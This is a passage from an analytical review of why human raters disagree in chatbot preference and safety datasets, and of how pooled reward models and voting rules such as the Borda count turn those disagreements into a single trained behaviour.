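Task underspecification and response style account for most of the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of cases. The bereavement pair has both problems. The mourner who doesn't know what to do may be asking for instructions or expressing distress, and the blunt reply is a list, a format some people dislike regardless of content. The model could ask the user what they meant, but that wouldn't change how a rater feels about lists.

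Why raters disagree also depends on which prompts the developer collects. Safety and differences between two refusals were common causes of disagreement in MultiPref, but neither appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than raters' errors. Their method supports this only in part, because they inferred the causes from the replies and didn't ask the raters. Their "errors" class covers mistakes in the replies, and they have no category for raters who skimmed or misclicked. Nearly any two replies differ in length or layout, so they could easily have attributed a careless vote to response style. Assigning causes is also partly a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 and 0.58.

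Occasional slips could produce many diverging pairs. Suppose all raters favour the same reply in each pair but pick the wrong one 10% of the time, and ignore ties and slight preferences. Four raters would then all agree on 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 66% of pairs and diverge on the other 34%, close to MultiPref's 39%. With three raters, 27% would diverge, close to HelpSteer2's 24%. But slips at this rate would give a kappa of about 0.64, far above the 0.27 and 0.39 in the two datasets. So the raters must either have different preferences or be much noisier than this. Repeated ratings would be needed to find out which.

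### Safety and offence

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes ratings collected to study how people's backgrounds affect what they consider unsafe. Raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving bad answers. In the larger of two sets, 173 raters from India and the United States supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. In the smaller set, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered yes to any question, the researchers counted that rater as judging the conversation unsafe.

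For the smaller set, a trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of conversations. The expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The way the researchers combined the questions doesn't explain why the majority found fewer conversations unsafe, because raters who can object on any of 16 grounds should object more often.

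Majority voting may explain part of the gap. Only a third of all ratings were "unsafe", so many conversations that a large minority rated unsafe would have counted as safe. The experts also came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so their verdicts are probably closer to rule labels than the crowd's.

Which ethnic group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a measure of reliability between raters, but white raters agreed most by two measures of how strongly a group's votes concentrate on one answer. Like kappa and raw agreement, the two kinds of measure can give different results when a group gives nearly every conversation the same label. The groups were small, with 13 to 25 people each after the researchers removed unreliable raters.

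*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 of the 4,554 English-language comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from every region rated each comment. The paper reports substantial regional differences, but its agreement figures suggest that these are modest. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region's raters and everyone else.

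The largest relative gap was in sub-Saharan Africa, where raters agreed with one another at 0.14 and with outsiders at 0.10. In absolute terms, two people from the region agreed only slightly more than two people from different continents, although the ratio Davani and colleagues report, 1.36, makes the regional effect look strong. Gelfand's survey of strictness likewise found most of the variation within nations. Overall agreement in Davani's study was bound to be low because the researchers drew half the comments mainly from those that earlier raters had disagreed about.

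Grouping raters by moral values did not consistently produce higher agreement within groups. Davani and colleagues sorted raters into six clusters using a questionnaire about values such as care, loyalty and purity. Agreement within one cluster reached 0.18. But in the cluster that least endorsed the questionnaire's statements, raters agreed less with one another (0.07) than with raters outside the cluster (0.10).

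Comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation seemed to divide the regions most. The researchers took each region's majority vote on whether a comment was offensive and calculated the standard deviation of the eight votes. It averaged 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for a random selection of disputed ones. But if each region's vote were a coin toss, the average would be 0.46. When opinion within every region is about evenly split and each region has only a few raters, the majorities will differ by chance. The result is therefore better evidence of disagreement within regions than between them.

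### Which replies raters see

Disagreement in preference data also depends on which replies the developer offers. PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores, contains replies from 21 language models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations, with an emphasis on controversial and value-laden topics. *PRISM-X* (2026) adds that the participants lived in 75 countries and included 300-person samples from both the UK and the US, each matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Before the conversations, participants described their values and wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. They then scored several models' replies to their first message and continued with the model they had rated highest.

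This design links every score to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. But each prompt has only one rater, so the data can't show whether a second person would have given the same score. If older participants give lower scores, they may be harsher judges, or they may have asked questions that the models answered badly.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, studied whether preference datasets include the choices on which people disagree. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, people chose among four replies. Two represented opposite values, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. Most prompts concerned two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and concern for security ("survival") versus self-expression.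 The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant contrast and averaged each person's scores.

In every country, people's averages clustered around "balanced", but a substantial number fell into each of the four combinations of values. Chance accounts for some of this spread. If the two contrasts had equal numbers of prompts, each person saw about seven per contrast. People who chose at random among the three scored replies would also average 0.5 over seven prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so they too would fall into all four combinations.

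When tested in English, all 21 language models gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive replies. Only 41% of people scored as at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest-scoring models. When the researchers sampled four replies from one model, as developers commonly do to collect preferences, the set included a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average.

One of their examples is close to the bereavement pair. A user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want the reply to affirm their faith, while others would want a secular reminder that healing takes time. If every reply shown is secular, raters can't express this preference and may choose based on length instead. This may partly explain why style featured so prominently in the disagreements that Zhang, Wang and colleagues classified.

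Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a simple remedy. They asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how opinion on a single prompt is distributed. Raters also explained 44% of their choices, which removes some of the guesswork from classifying the causes of disagreement later. Because the replies are deliberately different, agreement rates from this dataset won't be directly comparable with those from 2022.

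### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all able to read English, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal answer may be subjective. They ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec.

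People agreed with this automated ranker about 80% of the time. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed parts of the Spec as a result.

The 80% measures how often people agree with the ranker, not with each other. If it refers to pairs of replies, and people disagree with the ranker independently of one another, two people would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. The 80% is also weak evidence that people endorse the Spec. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec, so a similar model might have matched people's rankings fairly well without the Spec.

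In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons for the same participants' preferences. For each prompt, participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its positively rated criteria included leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and giving relevant Islamic context. Only the participant who added a criterion rated it, so a positive rating can represent one person's wish.

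For many prompts, the researchers found that no single reply could satisfy every view. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether a reply should be warm or direct, much like the choice in the bereavement pair. The researchers released all the usable criteria and a shorter version that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

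In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new replies, and the researchers tested whether scores based on the criteria predicted the rankings. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs, but they matched individual people's choices only a little over 60% of the time. A developer who tests a model only against the average would therefore overestimate how well it suits individual users.

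### Whether demographics predict labels

If demographics predicted labels well, a developer could learn a lot about a group's opinions by recruiting a few of its members. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, tested how well demographics predict labels in four datasets of comments rated for offensiveness, toxicity or hatefulness, including D3CODE. Their statistical model predicts each label from the rater's traits, the comment's wording and the interactions between the two, since a trait may matter more for some wordings than for others. It also gives every rater and every comment a separate baseline, because some people rate everything harshly and some comments offend nearly everyone. They tested hundreds of possible effects, shrinking weak or uncertain ones towards zero and keeping only those whose 90% credible interval excluded zero.

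In two of the datasets, POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, no rater trait had an effect by itself. Wording accounted for 5 of the 7 effects that survived in POPQUORN and 11 of the 15 in Measuring Hate Speech. The others were interactions. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In Measuring Hate Speech, age mattered most at the political extremes, where older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, and older liberals gave higher ratings.

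An earlier analysis of POPQUORN found clear demographic effects. The two analyses differ because the earlier one did not give each rater their own baseline, so it treated each person's many ratings as independent evidence about their group. The Bangla emoji benchmark had the same weakness, with thousands of judgements but only three raters. If one woman and one man each rated 10,000 comments and her average was higher, an analysis without rater baselines would produce a very small p-value for gender, even though it had data from only one person of each sex.

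Maurer and colleagues reran the earlier analysis with and without rater baselines:

| | Comment baselines only | Comment and rater baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of being Black, in points on a five-point scale | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| Standard error | 0.045 | 0.160 |
| p-value | 0.00004 | 0.24 |
| Significant demographic effects | 14 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The estimated effect hardly changed, but its standard error became 3.6 times as large. The usual formula for repeated ratings shows what this implies. If each rater gives m ratings, and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person after allowing for the comments, ignoring the repetition understates the variance of a group difference by a factor of

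1 + (m − 1)ρ

In POPQUORN, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings, so m is about 50. The variance grew by a factor of 3.6², or about 13, which gives a ρ of roughly 0.24. When comparing groups, one person's 50 ratings therefore provide only about as much information as four independent ones.

The corrected analysis doesn't rule out an effect of demographics. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of being Black runs from about −0.13 to 0.50 points, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a fairly large one. Maurer and colleagues also acknowledge that the main analysis is conservative by design, because it shrinks uncertain effects.

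Some of the surviving interactions may be exaggerated for a similar reason. People of the same age may differ in how strongly they react to hateful words, but the model only adjusts for each rater's baseline, not for their sensitivity to wording. The researchers say that including individual sensitivities would have been computationally infeasible. The model therefore treats one person's repeated reactions to hateful words as largely independent evidence about their age group. Another interaction, between being Hindu and text with slang or misspellings, seems to be a coincidence of which comments those raters received.

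Maurer and colleagues used the remaining two datasets to check whether the effects recur. They randomly divided D3CODE's raters into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, including the effect of how much a rater values care, meaning the protection of vulnerable people. In three subsets of the last dataset, which contains comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, the only traits with consistent effects were the rater's opinions of the particular comment, such as whether it should be removed. Those opinions explain little, since people who want a comment removed can be expected to call it toxic.

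Some of the studies that Maurer and colleagues review found that ratings differ by country, race, gender or age, and others found no such differences. Two of the studies that found differences, one on race and one on gender and age, did not include rater baselines, so their results may be less certain than reported. This problem is less likely to affect the work of Christopher Homan and colleagues (2024), who used multilevel models, which can include such baselines. They found differences between groups defined by combinations of traits, particularly race and gender.

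Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) found that more conservative raters gave lower toxicity scores to anti-Black statements but higher scores to comments in African American English. A general habit of scoring harshly or leniently can't produce both results. In a dataset with equal numbers of each kind of comment, the two effects could cancel out, making political views seem not to matter. This may partly reconcile the conflicting findings, because a trait can affect how a person labels particular content without affecting their average score.

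Some researchers predicted individual labels more accurately when they added demographic information, but others found no convincing benefit. A developer should therefore recruit a varied group of raters, but shouldn't assume that one woman's label represents the opinion of women in general.

### Keeping disagreement and removing errors

The case for keeping every label is strongest when a comment affects some people more than others. Maurer and colleagues give the example of slurs aimed at women, which the women in D3CODE tended to rate as more offensive. If most raters happened to be men, a majority vote could erase the opinion of the people the slur targets. Developers can also combine individual labels later, but they can't recover them from a majority vote. HelpSteer2 originally left out pairs with high disagreement and included only combined labels, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues needed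 its creators' help to obtain and release the individual ones.

But some labels contain no information about the rater's opinion of the item. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters in their smaller set, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. In D3CODE, raters could say that they didn't understand a comment, and they did so about 6% of the time in North America, Oceania and Western Europe, but only about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. Raters in mostly English-speaking countries are unlikely to have understood English comments less well, so people elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead. Those guesses would be non-attitudes, but they could look like a cultural difference in the data.

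A developer who removes labels needs evidence of error that doesn't depend on the rater's opinion. Davani and colleagues mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each person's task and excluded anyone who failed one of these checks. A careful rater could pass them and still hold any view about the disputed comments. Very fast answers are also reasonable grounds for suspicion. Giving every conversation the same label is weaker evidence, because someone who sincerely believes a chatbot's words can't harm anyone would call them all safe.

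Noise can be hard to separate from real preferences, as the cleaning of the CoVal data shows. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to discard criteria such as "Yes" and "+1", which contain nothing a developer could use. They also discarded criteria that seemed too subjective to apply, and some of those may have expressed real preferences.

Aroyo and colleagues concede that even with 104 usable raters per conversation, more work is needed to distinguish sincere disagreement from careless rating, poor task design and low-quality items.

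## What a single reward model learns from raters who disagree

Even developers who keep every rater's label usually fit one reward model to all of them, so each reply gets a single score. That score can't show why raters disagreed. With three or more replies to compare, the scores can also rank one reply above another that most raters prefer to it.

### Different populations, identical labels

A 60:40 split on the bereavement pair gives the same score gap, 0.41, whether 60% of raters would always choose the gentle reply or every rater would choose it six times in ten. If each label comes from a different rater, no analysis of the labels can tell these two populations apart, because in both cases each new label has a 60% chance of favouring the gentle reply, whatever the earlier ones were.

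Asking each rater to label the same comparison twice can show whether raters have fixed, opposing preferences or each waver between the replies. Let p be the probability that a particular rater chooses the gentle reply. With one label per rater, only the average of p can be estimated, which is 0.6. With two, the share of raters who choose the gentle reply both times also gives the average of p². That average is 0.6 if preferences are fixed and 0.36 if every rater chooses the gentle reply with probability 0.6. Subtracting 0.6² gives the variance of p between raters, which is 0.24 if preferences are fixed and zero if everyone wavers equally. The calculation assumes that raters don't repeat their first answer from memory.

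Knowing which rater made each judgement can help even when no item is repeated, provided each person judges several pairs. For example, a rater with a lasting dislike of condolences from machines should also choose blunt replies to other mourners. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out which types of rater a population contains, and in what proportions. With only one comparison each, a population of indifferent raters looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. The two-comparison result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that a person's liking for a reply is a weighted sum of known features.

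Some datasets have many labels per rater (almost 1,500 in Anthropic's), but standard training ignores which rater gave each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the rater's passing mood and the question the rater answered. The researchers used Anthropic's data to test the effect of mixing answers to different questions. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in one half of the data and the more harmless reply in the other. The test used pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness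 labels and 25.1% for one trained on both, with no record of which question the rater had answered.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two replies' scores. In practice, the gap may not narrow when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues, who classified the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also trained reward models on both datasets. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the reply it preferred.

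| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Preferences diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Training on every label lowered the models' confidence, but by about as much on agreed pairs as on disputed ones. A confidence of 0.66 isn't obviously too high for the disputed pairs, since some were three-to-one splits. The 0.67 on agreed pairs is more clearly too low. The test pairs were new to the models, so they had to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree, and these models, built on a fairly small language model, mostly couldn't do that.

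One alternative is to give each reply an average score and a spread. Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't determine both. The probability of a choice depends on the gap between the averages divided by the combined spread, so multiplying every average and every spread by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. They prove that two absolute judgements of each reply would determine both, for instance whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. But their experiments took these judgements from other reward models and from language models, so the learned spread may not match the spread of human opinion.

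### A third reply that changes the winner

Suppose the developer adds a third reply, C, alongside the gentle reply A and the blunt reply B. C is B's list with a dozen more tasks, most of which could wait for months. Sixty percent of raters rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% dislike condolences from a machine so much that they rank the replies B, C, A. Everyone chooses according to their ranking, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair.

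| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first reply | Fitted Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but its average win rate is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6, while B's is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7 and C's is (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. If A's score is set at 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, when 60% choose A. Scores on a single line can't reproduce all three results, and the best fit misses each by about 18 percentage points.

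Reinforcement learning can then enlarge B's small lead, as in the example of raters under strain. With the same penalty strength of 0.1, it multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(0.305 / 0.1), or about 21. A language model that initially gave A and B equally often would then give B about 95% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model always ranks replies by their average win rates. This is the same order given by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which options earn points for their place on each ballot. The proof uses the fact that when no small change to a reply's score can improve the fit, the reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. In the table, A's predictions of 42% and 78% add up to 120%, as do its two results of 60%. A reply with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the actual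 win rates come in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual wins back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The theorem requires comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, unlimited labels, and a model that can set each reply's score independently. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice.

The choice of pairs matters most in this example. If the developer never shows raters C, A wins. Near-copies can also change the result, and language models produce many of them. Suppose the set contains four slightly different versions of B, and raters split evenly between any two of them. Each version's average win rate falls to (0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.58, so A comes first with 0.6, the same rate as before. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide what counts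 as close.

A real reward model also can't set each score freely, because the same parameters score every reply. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two replies in the opposite order to a unanimous vote. For example, if raters usually preferred longer replies elsewhere in the data, a model that relied mainly on length could score reply C above reply B because C is longer, even though every rater preferred B. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common.

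The shortage of labels is a more basic problem. When a dataset has only one pair of replies per prompt, no reply has an average win rate against several others, so the theorem can apply only loosely, to kinds of reply that the model treats as similar across prompts.

Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before training use a different rule, known in voting theory as the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. This seemingly routine preprocessing step can therefore determine which reply the model learns to give.

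### Whether B is the wrong winner

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a known failing of the Borda count is that it can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head-to-head. A is such an option. The case for B is that no rater ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies over those with intense but narrower support. Critics of the rule object that this rewards blandness.

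The case for B as a compromise is weak here because it depends on C. When raters see only the original pair, 60% of them rank B last, and adding a worse version of B doesn't make B kinder. C still provides some information, because the 40% prefer even a padded list to the gentle reply, which suggests that they dislike the gentle reply a good deal. The best argument for the Borda count is that a reply's place in a ranking roughly indicates how strongly people feel about it.

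Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the majority values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.9, B averages 0.94 and A averages 0.6. If the majority's values are instead 1, 0.1 and 0, and the minority's are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, A averages 0.92 and B averages 0.46. Both sets of values fit the same rankings, so the comparisons can't show which reply does more good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit applies to comparison data in general, however many labels a developer collects.

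Their own example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, but a minority needs that information badly. The pooled labels count against mentioning the grants, even though mentioning them would do more good on average. The researchers also find that pooling does rank replies by average value when the variation in raters' reactions is independent and follows the same pattern for every reply. That may be true of momentary wavering, but probably not of lasting differences in taste, since people disagree more about a gentle reply than about a correct train time.

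Under the Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If just over a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would win. Paid raters who see one pair at a time have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers who pool labels are already using an opaque voting rule. They recommend choosing the rule openly, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can combine their members' preferences.

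They use an example with 23 voters and three options to show how much the winner depends on the voting rule. From best to worst, four voters rank the options XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. The Borda count puts Z first, with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and then X beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which forms a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest result, X's win over Y, and Y comes first.

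Better mathematics can't remove the need to choose how to combine raters' rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He proved that if such a rule follows unanimous preferences and orders any two options solely by how people rank those two, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. The pooled reward model avoids dictatorship by violating the second condition, since adding C changes the order of A and B. Conitzer and colleagues note that rules generally have to weaken that condition.

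Their argument also covers decisions made before preferences are counted, such as whose preferences matter and in what form to collect them. They suggest that a model could give different replies with different probabilities, or list several answers that together represent what people want, rather than give a single best reply.

Social choice theory fits language models imperfectly. Arrow's theorem concerns complete rankings of a fixed list, but a rater usually sees only two of a practically unlimited number of replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that the model changes as developers collect data, so the options change too. The theory can show that a rule which protects majorities will sometimes choose A where the Borda count chooses B, but it can't determine which properties a developer should value or whose complaint should matter more.

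### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far short a trained model could fall if comparisons can't identify the reply with the highest average value. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility that any model could achieve divided by the trained model's average utility, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half the average utility they could have had.

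Their analysis covers a single prompt and an unlimited number of raters, each of whom has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply. Raters choose between two replies, x and y, by a personal version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_x − u_y)))

The number β describes how reliably people choose the reply they value more. With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

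F = (β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. A pooled reward model can do worse than F, but no worse than F² if nothing limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (F) | Upper limit for pooling (F²) |
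|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent. If a rater wavers between similar replies but almost never between very different ones, how often they pick one reply over another shows how strongly they prefer it. That information is lost when a rater always picks the better reply, however slight the difference, because their choices then show only the order. In the example with A, B and C, raters never waver, so these bounds guarantee nothing.

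The bound F also comes from an unusual population. With β at 4.6, for example, 1% of raters value one reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 99% value that reply at 0 and each of the others at about 0.0043. Every comparison then splits evenly, because a few strong preferences balance many weak ones. If there are many replies, no method can find the one the 1% favour, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other. The averages are only 0.01 and 0.0043, so almost nobody gets much from any reply. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities would leave the choices unchanged and bring the ratio close to 1. Distortion figures are therefore meaningful only if zero utility has a definite meaning, such as a useless reply.

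Gölz and colleagues find that pooling does much worse once training keeps the language model close to its starting point, as RLHF normally does. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two replies in each pair independently. In their exponential example, most comparisons involve a reply that the starting model rarely produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well, but as a result it fits the replies the language model will choose between less well. Datasets that take replies from many models, as PRISM does, risk this mismatch. The risk is smaller when the replies come from the model the developer is about to train, but nobody has yet worked out how large the distortion can be in that case.

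Assuming one comparison per rater is often too pessimistic, since most raters label many items. With enough repeated answers from each person, a developer could in principle estimate everyone's utilities and choose the best reply. The assumption that all raters share one β is more doubtful, because some people answer less consistently than others.

Knowing which groups a user belongs to can also help. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that gives different groups different mixes of replies and achieves the bound F for every group at once, even when groups overlap. The paper tests the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person from those ratings. With this method, the best single mix for the worst-served group was worth 1.08 times what its members received. The worst-served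 group's ratio was 1.28 under Nash learning without group information, and 1.12 when everyone got the four coffees at random.

So ignoring the groups served the worst-off group less well than not learning at all. But the researchers picked some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that uses groups. They also prove that the loss nearly disappears when a group's members share a favourite. Maurer and colleagues found that demographic traits predict labels only weakly, so groups defined by age or gender may rarely agree that closely about chatbot replies.

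### Several acceptable replies and one winner

A forced choice can also create a winner among replies that people find equally acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge three AI replies to each of 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged each set of replies, and they could accept all, some or none. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of the three people. The researchers conclude that keeping a single winner would discard replies with majority support, often because they reflect a different but valid cultural perspective.

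The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of replies overall. If each judgement were independent and had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more replies with majority support. The figure therefore shows that people were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed about particular replies. The written reasons are better evidence of distinct perspectives, although the paper presents only a few as illustrations.

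Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner per prompt distorts which reply looks most popular. The first reply won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, even though the second had the most acceptances in total. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so these counts depend heavily on how ties were broken. If judgements were independent and ties went to the earlier reply, the expected counts would be 58, 35 and 14, so the first reply's lead is probably a product of the tie-breaking.

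In 70% of cases, a person accepted more than one reply to the same prompt. A standard comparison between two of those replies would still have recorded one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Many such comparisons would produce only a small gap in a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning can then train a model to give the higher-scoring reply almost every time. Developers could treat such pairs as ties if they asked raters whether each reply is acceptable, as well as which they prefer.

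The paper's opening example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Some people would accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed. One reply can satisfy both groups by giving both dates and explaining them. The raters who disagree about the mourner are harder to satisfy together, since a reply can't both offer condolences and leave them out.

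## Training experiments that vary the raters and the handling of disagreement

Since one reply can't suit every rater, developers have to decide whose labels to train on and how to combine them. To find out how much these decisions matter, researchers have trained the same language models several times, changing only whose labels they used or how they handled disagreements between raters.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

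For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people online, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person judged five chatbot replies to prompts about gender, some of them openly hostile to women. The replies came from an open model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each reply was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful and stereotyped. About three people judged each of the 1,761 replies, for 27,375 ratings in all.

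Raters gave different answers in 85% of cases, but this figure counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure of agreement. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups compared, so raters in the same group still differed a good deal.

The paper reports that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Its extended version (2025) shows that this is an odds ratio of 0.82, so if 30% of women called a reply toxic, about 26% of comparable men would. The paper also reports that Black participants' ratings for emotional awareness were "44% higher" than white participants', which means that if half of white participants found a reply emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

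The analysis gave each participant their own baseline, which avoids the mistake that Maurer and colleagues found in earlier work. But it tested 70 demographic effects, and seven were significant, when three or four would be expected by chance. Some of the seven, such as men's lower ratings for stereotyping, are too strong to be due to chance. The evidence that conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness is weaker (p = 0.01).

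Ali and colleagues then trained seven fairly small language models on one group's ratings at a time. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes each chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored their replies from 0 to 1 for toxicity and judged whether each was emotionally aware. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware replies about 5 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was similar.

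Every group contributed the same number of ratings, so the amount of data doesn't explain these gaps, but the particular people in each group might. Only 138 participants were Black, and all seven models learned from the same people's ratings. The models' agreement shows that the two sets of ratings differ, but not that a new sample of participants would produce the same gap. Training models on two random halves of a single group would show how far apart such models end up by chance.

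The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the replies than white participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. If GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to the white participants', it would give these models lower scores even if Black users found them more aware. Human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but this check involved only two experts and 50 replies. A more informative test would have members of each group judge the models trained on their own group's ratings.

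### How much of the effect comes from more labels

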